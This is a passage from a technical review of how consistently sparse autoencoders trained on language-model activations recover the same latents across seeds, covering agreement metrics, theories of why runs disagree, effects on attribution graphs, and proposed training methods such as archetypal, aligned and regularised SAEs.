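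The measured agreement depends heavily on the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares two BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, one trained on 50 million tokens and the other on 500 million. By the strict definition, they share 73% of latents at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

A mean similarity also needs to be compared with a chance level. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, computes the same score for two random dictionaries of the same size. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.15, so a score of 0.8 is far above it. The chance level can be much higher in small experiments. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests has 16 true directions in eight dimensions, where random dictionaries would score roughly 0.6. In that test, a TopK SAE matched the true directions with a score of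 0.97, while an L1 SAE scored 0.63, hardly better than chance.

### Low agreement in wide TopK dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose first published the best-known measurements in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on eight billion tokens, using the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

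EleutherAI's blog post reports 53% for what looks like the same Pythia setup. Neither text explains the difference, so it's best not to draw strong conclusions from gaps of ten percentage points between studies.

Paulo and Belrose then trained more seeds on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear almost every time and others almost never.

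Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average share was about 0.75, with many latents near 1, a smaller group near 0 and relatively few in between. Ordinary use doesn't require this many runs, but a handful gives only a rough estimate for each latent. For a latent that reappears half the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.18 with eight comparison runs and 0.05 with 95.

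Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings:

- **Width:** wider dictionaries had less overlap.
- **Active latents:** raising k reduced the overlap.
- **Training time:** longer training increased it.
- **Sparsity rule:** on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, both plain and Gated, had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.
- **Layer:** overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

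Latents that fire more often also tend to match better across runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, mean similarity was 0.51 for pairs that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the 33 pairs that fired most often. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the rarest latents tended to be unique to one run, although many unshared latents fired more often than latents found in every run.

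### Unshared latents can still be interpretable

Some of the unshared latents appear to be interpretable, so a researcher can't simply discard them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose measured this with automated interpretability scores, testing each latent's description on 200 passages. The latent fired on half of them, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score over all latents was 0.72. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

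For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 to it, and its description was about short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked examples with a good description in one run and a poor one in the other, so these examples don't show how often this happens. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear in another run, and a single run probably misses some interpretable latents.

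Matched latents with high similarity usually have similar descriptions. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how closely the descriptions of matched latents agreed, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Song and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the pessimism about SAE consistency. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, which seem incompatible with 42% and 30%. Paulo and Belrose measured the 30% figure on a TopK SAE, but Song and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to standard L1 SAEs, which would suggest that switching to TopK solves the problem.

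Much of the gap comes from the choice of metric. Paulo and Belrose's 42% requires both encoder and decoder directions to match, while Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. In Song and colleagues' comparison of two TopK runs on Pythia, 13,640 of the 16,383 matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7. At least 54% must be above 0.7 for the mean to reach 0.82. Gerasimov and colleagues' average of 75%, from SAEs of the same width, falls within this range.

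The settings differ too. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures show what is achievable rather than typical. On Pythia they also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, and they read activations from the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output). Training length can't explain Song and colleagues' higher agreement, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased agreement.

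Some real difference seems to remain. The averages in EleutherAI's post imply a mean similarity below 0.72 in its Pythia comparison, compared with Song and colleagues' 0.82. Width alone doesn't convincingly explain the gap, since the Gemma SAEs had 65,536 latents and still reached 0.79. But they were narrower relative to the activations, with 28 latents per dimension compared with 43 in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs.

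Well-tuned TopK SAEs of moderate width probably reproduce more than half of their latents across training runs, and very wide ones may reproduce less than a third. Neither result supports assuming that a latent found in one run would appear in any other.

### Whether L1 or TopK agrees better

The studies directly contradict each other on the sparsity rule. Song and colleagues' best PW-MCC for each kind of SAE was:

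| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

L1 comes last on both models, while Paulo and Belrose found that it agreed better than TopK. Earlier work supports their finding. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds learned similar directions. Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in such earlier studies at over 90%, and suggest it was that high because the SAEs were narrower and of a different type. Width doesn't explain Braun and colleagues' result very well, because their SAEs started with 46,080 latents. About 26,000 were alive in the run they analysed, which is close to the width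 of Paulo and Belrose's own GPT-2 SAEs.

Dead and rare latents could explain part of the contradiction. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs almost never fired, and these contributed little to the score. If dead latents match at the chance level of 0.15 and the others match as well as TopK latents do, about half of the L1 dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. That is a large share, so the L1 recipe may also have been poor. On Pythia, the largest penalty tried gave the best result, so an even larger one might have done better. Comparing only live latents at the same L0 would be a fairer test.

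Matryoshka SAEs score low on agreement between runs, even though they do best on absorption. Someone who switches to them to get reliable detectors may get a dictionary that varies more between runs.

The training objective also affects how far two runs agree. Braun and colleagues also trained L1 SAEs only to preserve the language model's output, without reconstructing the activations. Those SAEs learned quite different latents with different seeds, so evidently many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. Adding a reconstruction loss at later layers made the latents similar across seeds again.

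### More data makes dictionaries more alike

Reconstruction converges much sooner than the dictionary does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. It scored reconstruction from 0 to 1 by how much of the language model's predictive performance remained when the SAE's output replaced the model's activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the 5-million-token runs scored on average only 0.007 lower than the 500-million-token run, and the 50-million-token runs scored 0.002 lower.

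The share of latents that strictly matched the reference was much lower and still rising:

| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, L1 | 24% | 29% | 32% |

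The trend fits the other evidence. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, and Song and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs were still becoming more alike after 500 million tokens. A run of 50 million tokens may be enough to compare reconstruction error between settings, but it's too short to support claims about particular latents.

It is less clear that the variety of data is what matters. The paper says that each activation was used only once and that the number of optimisation steps was the same for every budget, but with a fixed batch size these can't both be true. If the small runs also had fewer updates, their latents may have had less time to move into place. The experiment also doesn't compare two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens. They might share only half their latents, in which case 29% would be closer to convergence than it looks.

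### Runs that share their starting weights

The SAEs in that study almost certainly began from the same weights. Of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, two have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents per SAE, the probability of two such matches among three pairs by chance is less than one in ten million. The obvious explanation is that the two latents in each of these pairs started with the same weights.

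If both runs started from the same weights, the table measures how much the data changes the result, and independent seeds would probably agree less. Shared starting weights would also distort the comparison between L1 and BatchTopK. A latent that dies early in both runs stays close to its initial direction, so it counts as a nearly perfect match even though it has learned nothing in either run. This might explain why L1 SAEs already matched on 19% to 28% of latents after 5 million tokens, while BatchTopK SAEs matched on 1% or 2%.

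The paper's looser measure, counterpart agreement, has the same weakness. It measures how often the encoder and decoder matchings give the same counterpart, however low the similarity. For BatchTopK on Gemma, agreement was 67% after only 5 million tokens. Pair 2782 had an average similarity below 0.2, so some of this agreement may be left over from the initial weights.

Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection. Balagansky and colleagues had used these SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think that work's positive results probably depend on the shared seed. With the same seed, SAEs of the same width at neighbouring layers can start with identical directions, which makes their latents easier to match.

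No comparison among Gemma Scope's SAEs can therefore show how much their latents depend on the seed. The simplest way to check whether two SAEs come from independent runs is to count how many matched latents have the same index. For independent runs, the expected number is about one in the whole dictionary.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether matched latents have the same effect on a vision model's output. The test removes one latent's contribution from the model's activations, records how the output changes, and repeats this with the matched latent from another run. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

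Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width. No pair passed when one of the two SAEs had random decoder directions.

Li also gives a formula for the corresponding error at the layer where the SAE reads its activations:

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those activations. If two latents fire identically (ρ = r = 1) and c = 0.7, the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit of 0.25. The most favourable r only lowers it to 0.51. To get below the limit, cρ has to be at least 0.87.

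This error predicted whether a pair would pass the full test, with at most 1.3% of predictions wrong in any setting. A rule based only on encoder and decoder directions was wrong in at most 3.4% of cases, but it required a decoder similarity of 0.96. By this standard, many latents that count as shared at a threshold of 0.7 are related but not interchangeable.

The range of 12% to 70% may not carry over to language models. Each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, and in one setting an average of 552 of its 6,144 latents fired at once. But the formula applies to any SAE, and computing ρ and r only requires running both SAEs on the same activations. Researchers who want to reuse an intervention from one run in another should check ρ and r as well as the decoder similarity.

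### Agreement is not accuracy

Two runs can disagree even when both have learned correct directions. In one test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true directions. The SAEs matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but matched each other with a score of only 0.77. With twice as many latents as directions, each direction has several good candidates, and different runs learn different ones. With 80 latents and 800 directions, the scores were 0.75 against the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

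Runs can also agree on the wrong features. For example, when L0 is too low, the data determines which blend of features lowers the error most, so two seeds can learn the same blend. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may be a sign of this.

This matters because they recommend using PW-MCC to choose k. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs agreed most at k = 80, among values from 20 to 640. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's decoder-similarity measure gave about 200 for the same layer, using BatchTopK SAEs. On Pythia, agreement was highest at k = 20, the smallest value tested, so the true peak may be lower. Agreement is useful for ruling out settings where the dictionary is mostly arbitrary, but it shouldn't be the only basis for choosing k.

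### The choice of training text

All of these comparisons use text from one source, so they don't show how much of a dictionary comes from the text and how much from the language model. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs depend heavily on their training dataset. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that SAEs agree better across seeds when they train on text generated by the language model. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that external text can be partly unfamiliar to the model.

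Training on a different sample of text from the same source seems to affect agreement less. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, L1 SAEs learned similar directions even when a new seed changed both the starting weights and the text selected.

Deliberately skewing the selection of training activations does change the result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. For the 5-million-token budget on Gemma, the second method raised the mean norm of the training activations by 29%. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well but had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons across models and budgets.

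To measure how much the training text affects agreement, a researcher needs at least four runs, with two seeds on each of two corpora. For example, SAEs trained on different corpora might share 30% of their latents. If two seeds on the same corpus share only 35%, the text accounts for little of the disagreement between corpora. If they share 80%, the text accounts for most of it.

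## Why training runs disagree

Two runs with the same data and settings would produce the same dictionary if the loss had a single best dictionary and training always found it. A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives four conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents, apart from their order: the SAEs minimise the same loss, both samples represent the full distribution well, training reaches the optimum, and every optimal dictionary contains the same directions.

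Paulo and Belrose's runs disagreed even though they used the same data, so either the runs ended at different imperfect solutions or several dictionaries are equally good. More training reduces this disagreement only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappear in other runs fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

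### Many local optima

An SAE's loss isn't convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on the starting weights. Tang and colleagues show that a simplified version of the loss is biconvex as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. It is convex in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed, but not in both together.

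The smallest example is an SAE with one encoder weight a and one decoder weight b that has to reconstruct the number 1. Its error is (1 − ab)². At a = b = 0, changing either weight alone leaves the error at 1, although setting both to 1 would reduce it to 0.

Larger SAEs can have many such traps. Tang and colleagues' theorem on spurious minima implies that almost any way of grouping the features can produce one, and ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways. But the theorem applies only to the simplified loss, so nobody knows how many traps a real SAE has.

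Local optima explain how identical data can lead to different dictionaries, but not why those dictionaries perform so similarly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained eight TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, and all of them left between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance unexplained. The effects of thousands of small, independent local optima might average out to such similar totals, but that wouldn't explain why some latents reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none.

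Some evidence also suggests that trained SAEs get close to local optima. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that latents must meet at any local optimum of reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. For example, a latent can't fire only on inputs where another latent also fires, unless their directions are identical. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small had no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations did appear when Dorrell ran the same SAE on other layers, on French and German text, and on code, so the test isn't trivial. However, an SAE can pass it without being at a local optimum.

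Under this condition, an optimal dictionary can't contain both "labrador" and "dog" if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. Either feature splitting or absorption would resolve the conflict, so two seeds could presumably end up with different solutions, though Dorrell's experiments don't compare seeds.

Dorrell also shows that the problem is guaranteed to be convex once the dictionary has N(N+1)/2 latents for N activations, which is 5 × 10¹⁷ latents for a billion activations. At that width, one of the best solutions gives every activation its own latent, which reveals nothing about the model's features.

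### Several sets of directions for one plane

The other possible cause is that the loss has more than one best dictionary. Suppose a model represents a cyclical concept, such as the day of the week, as points spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Latents can't have negative activations, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. Two possible sets are:

| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
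|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Set B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Set A needs only its first direction to represent the point (1, 0), while set B needs the sum of its first and third. The reverse is true of (0.5, 0.87), which is the first direction in set B and the sum of the first two in set A. Almost every other point needs two latents from either set. Averaged over the circle, the two sets have the same error, L0 and total activation, so neither TopK nor an L1 penalty favours one of them.

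Set B is set A rotated by 60 degrees, and any other rotation works equally well. Both runs would have found the same plane, but the closest pairs of directions between the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the latents would count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is common. They found curved structures for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the structure. An SAE can cover such a curve with many different sets of latents, so they think dictionaries from different seeds may differ and still be equally valid.

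However, Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary is unique under strong assumptions. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, all combinations of K directions must occur with varied strengths, and no small set of directions may be close to linearly dependent. Any other exact dictionary of the same size must then use more than K latents on some input, and a smaller one must use at least 2K. The theorem doesn't apply to the circle because the three directions in each set are linearly dependent (they sum to zero).

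Peng and colleagues also found evidence that many common features have fixed directions. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had counterparts in all five wider SAEs, which had up to 131,072. Arbitrary directions would be unlikely to persist across widths. But the comparison varied the width instead of the seed and used text-embedding models.

### Which latents fail to reappear

The most detailed evidence on latents that don't reappear across runs comes from Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 GPT-2 SAEs, in which the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. One of their tables lists 52% of latents as stable and 10% as unstable, while another lists 45% and 8%. That leaves 38% or 47% in neither group, which is more than the "relatively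 few" they describe. Most of their analysis compares only the stable and unstable latents, so it provides little information about the ones in between.

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4% and 32%. One unstable latent fires on words starting with "Tro", while a stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100.

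The unstable latents also contribute less to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off a random set of stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly, and much less than removing the stable ones. The effect on the language model's predictions followed the same pattern when the team replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output.

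Differences in firing rates don't explain why stable latents have a larger effect. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, but the test removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Stable latents do have more very strong activations, which probably accounts for some of their larger effect.

The team's measurements suggest that the unstable latents occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for its own. The unstable latents also filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents.

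This supports basis ambiguity, in which different runs learn different directions within the same subspace. But the subspace is fairly large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Any two SAEs trained on the same activations will also tend to learn latents in the directions where those activations vary most, so some overlap would occur even without basis ambiguity.

A test on synthetic data shows that the mechanism can work. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. Across seeds, the latents for the 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

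Rotation within the plane probably can't explain such a low rate. If a run has four latents spread evenly around a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. The latents in the test must therefore have clustered in part of the plane or included directions from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not cause all of the instability in language models.

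### The same dictionary with different active latents

Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still disagree about which latents are active on an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this is possible in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* by constructing a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

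The core of the proof is a plane with four directions, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) has two exact codes:

$$(3,3) = 3\,(1,0) + 3\,(0,1) \approx 2.24\,(0.89, 0.45) + 2.24\,(0.45, 0.89)$$

Both codes use two latents, so a limit of two active latents allows either. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second, because its activations sum to about 4.5 instead of 6. This may be one reason SAEs trained with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 SAE with an L0 of 62, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with k = 64. However, the L1 SAE explained less variance (83% vs. 89%).

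The theorem shows only that such a dictionary exists. The dictionary in the proof is artificial because all its directions lie in a space with just k dimensions. The proof also allows negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't have.

A restricted isometry condition would rule out the ambiguity. It requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every code z with at most 2k non-zero entries:

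$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|W_{dec}\, z\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|_2^2, \qquad \delta < 1$$

If two codes with k active latents each give the same reconstruction, the decoder maps their difference, which has at most 2k non-zero entries, to zero. By the left-hand inequality, the difference must then be zero, so the codes are identical. The four-direction example violates the condition because the difference between its two codes, (3, 3, −2.24, −2.24), is far from zero but decodes to zero.

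Checking the condition directly is impossible in practice, because with 4,096 latents and k = 40 there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that come from pairs of real inputs. They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if both meet this weaker condition and reconstruct almost every input well, and if the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. While checking the proof with the Lean proof assistant, the team found one of these assumptions too weak and replaced it, so readers should use the corrected version.

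The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so it's unclear how much the theorem guarantees for them. Matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active per token in each run were active in both (an overlap of 0.40, the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

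The Pythia dictionaries weren't identical, so the low overlap can't be attributed to the ambiguity in the theorem alone. A test on synthetic data, using SAEs that allow negative activations, comes closer to isolating that ambiguity. The SAEs' dictionaries had a similarity of 0.94 between seeds, but their active latents had an overlap of only 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues used a separate sparse-coding algorithm to choose the active latents from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.91. The simple encoder therefore caused most of the disagreement. On Pythia, the same algorithm gave an overlap of only 0.35, so choosing active latents better may not be enough on real activations.

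### What the disagreement means

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. On this view, researchers can still use a latent to predict or change the model's behaviour, as long as they test that use directly. But the absence of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because another run might produce one.

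Song and colleagues believe that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should require it. On this view, low agreement is a reason to change the training settings before interpreting any latents. But in the circle example, tuning alone can't make runs agree on three directions, because the circle is evenly filled. If the training method added a rule for choosing between rotations, agreement would reflect the rule instead of the model.

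Nelson and colleagues call run-to-run agreement a "bare minimum" for some uses, because two different candidate mechanisms can't both be the true one. This is compatible with Bhalla and colleagues' claim that different dictionaries can be equally valid, because a valid description need not identify the model's mechanism. Sets A and B both describe the plane correctly, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from either set that the model uses those three particular directions.

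Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation, in which instability mostly affects latents that matter little. If they are right, a researcher can use a few extra runs to identify the stable latents, then rely on much of a single dictionary. However, they take one of their own experiments as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction. They built an SAE from latents that recur across runs, then trained it briefly to improve reconstruction, and some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often.

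This is only weak evidence against the reassuring view. The experiment started with latents chosen for their high reappearance rates, so even random drift during training would tend to lower those rates. In the masking test, unstable latents still had a small effect on average.

The share of unstable latents also varies widely, which is a bigger problem. It was 1.3% for 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but 47% for 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Dead latents may account for part of the Pythia figure. Even if the average effect of instability is small, it can matter to someone studying a rare concept, because a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 can be essential for that concept without noticeably changing the average loss.

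### What a circuit loses between seeds

Disagreement between runs also matters for circuit analysis. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. The entry for earlier latent i and later latent j is

$$W_{ji} = e_j^{\top} J\, d_i$$

where d_i is the decoder direction of the earlier latent, J is the derivative of the model's computation between the two layers, and e_j is the encoder direction of the later latent. Researchers usually keep only the latents that are active on the input they are studying.

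Li tested how much of such a graph is preserved when the seed changes, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32 on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li expressed each encoder and decoder direction from one seed as a combination of a few directions from the other, then used these combinations to rebuild the first seed's graph from the second's. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a graph of zeros scores 0.

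For the full graph, including inactive latents, these combinations scored 0.57, while pairing each latent with at most one counterpart scored only 0.22. A single direction from the other seed was an adequate match for only 20% of decoder directions. The remaining comparisons cover the part of the graph that researchers normally look at, which is the connections between the first seed's active latents:

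| Latents kept from the second seed | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.85 |
| Only its active latents | 0.47 |
| Its active latents, plus the tenth of the inactive ones closest to the cutoff | about 0.75 |

Most of the connections are therefore present in the second seed's SAEs, but many of them run through latents that just missed the top k. Adding the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding a random tenth recovered only 11%. A circuit can look half missing in another run because slightly different latents made the top k.

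The order of the training data also contributes to this disagreement. In two runs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in a different order, keeping only the active latents lowered the score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 drop between runs with different seeds.

Comparisons of circuits across seeds should therefore allow combinations of latents and include latents just below the cutoff. But the missing connections may matter less for the model's behaviour than the scores suggest. Li also switched off individual latents in a public pair of SAEs and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the correct verb form. Latents that crossed the cutoff and became active as a result accounted for only 8% of the change.

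## Training methods that make runs agree

Several properties of an SAE can differ between runs because ordinary training doesn't constrain them. Directions can rotate within a plane, a latent's encoder can drift away from its decoder, and two encoders can activate different latents from the same dictionary. Since 2025, several groups have proposed training methods that constrain some of these properties.

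A fair test of such a method uses different starting weights for each run and compares the results with those of ordinary SAEs of the same width and L0. Some reported gains come from weaker tests.

### Directions built from data points

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, tie the dictionary to the data. The k-means clustering algorithm first summarises the activations as a set of cluster centres c₁, …, c_r. Each decoder direction is then a weighted average of these centres:

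$$v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Every direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the centres, which is the region they enclose. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance outside this region. The constraint is intended to make runs on the same data find the same directions.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the reported gain in agreement to the starting point instead. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, k-means gives every run the same centres, and each decoder direction starts at one of them. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins. To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start. Agreement here is the mean cosine similarity of matched decoder directions:

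| SAE | Agreement, DINOv2 (images) | Explained variance | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, started at the centres | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start beats the archetypal SAE on both agreement and reconstruction. When each archetypal run instead started from its own random weights w_ij, nearest-neighbour similarity on Pythia was about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK. This gives no sign that the constraint helps, but it doesn't prove that the constraint itself slows convergence, because random mixtures of centres may be a poor starting point.

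The constraint also restricts only the lengths of the decoder vectors, not their directions, if the activations have a mean of zero and the centres span the whole space. The hull then surrounds the origin, so it contains a short enough vector in every direction.

If the mean activation is far from zero, all the centres point roughly towards it, so directions near the mean appear to agree whatever they represent. On Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung reduced the average cosine similarity between two different centres from 0.36 to 0.002 by subtracting the mean. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the activations in their paper, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

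Their own tests cover only images of rabbits and one layer of Pythia, and they are also the developers of a competing method.

### Constraining the weights

That competing method is *Aligned Training*, which requires the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be exactly 1. If an activation is 5 times the decoder direction, the latent's pre-activation is then also 5 (leaving out biases), and the reconstruction is exact. To enforce this, the method trains a free vector a_i and calculates the encoder direction e_i from it:

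$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}\, v_i$$

For v = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), the encoder direction is (1, 0.5). The method adds no hyperparameters and almost no computation.

In standard SAEs, many latents have an inner product near zero. A latent's inner product correlates (0.65) with how closely it matches a latent in another SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned TopK runs agreed with each other more than standard runs did throughout training.

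The paper's explanation is that the constraint stops the encoder and decoder from rotating independently. But the constraint fixes only one of the encoder direction's 2,304 degrees of freedom. A simpler explanation is that aligned training leaves almost no dead latents, which raises average agreement even if the live latents are no more reproducible. Comparing only live latents would distinguish between these explanations.

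*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead adds a small penalty on the squared weights. The reasoning is that when many solutions fit equally well, favoring small weights can lead different runs to the same one. In the language-model experiments, the penalty effectively acts only on the encoder, because training keeps each decoder direction at length one.

For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that strictly match across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 live latents at k = 40, so the number of matching latents rose much less sharply, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

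The paper suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn mostly the same ones, but does not test this. The baseline was also unusually poor. Paulo and Belrose used strict matching and still found that 42% of latents were shared on Pythia-160M without a weight penalty. So the penalty may mostly compensate for a dictionary that was too wide for its training run.

The paper also reports that the steering success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE had the valid description needed for testing. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the success rate to 8%.

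### Signed codes and a conditioned dictionary

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to TopK in their identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The first keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. A latent can then add or subtract its direction, so the SAE no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions.

The second change is a penalty on similar directions. For a set S of latents with directions of length one, it equals

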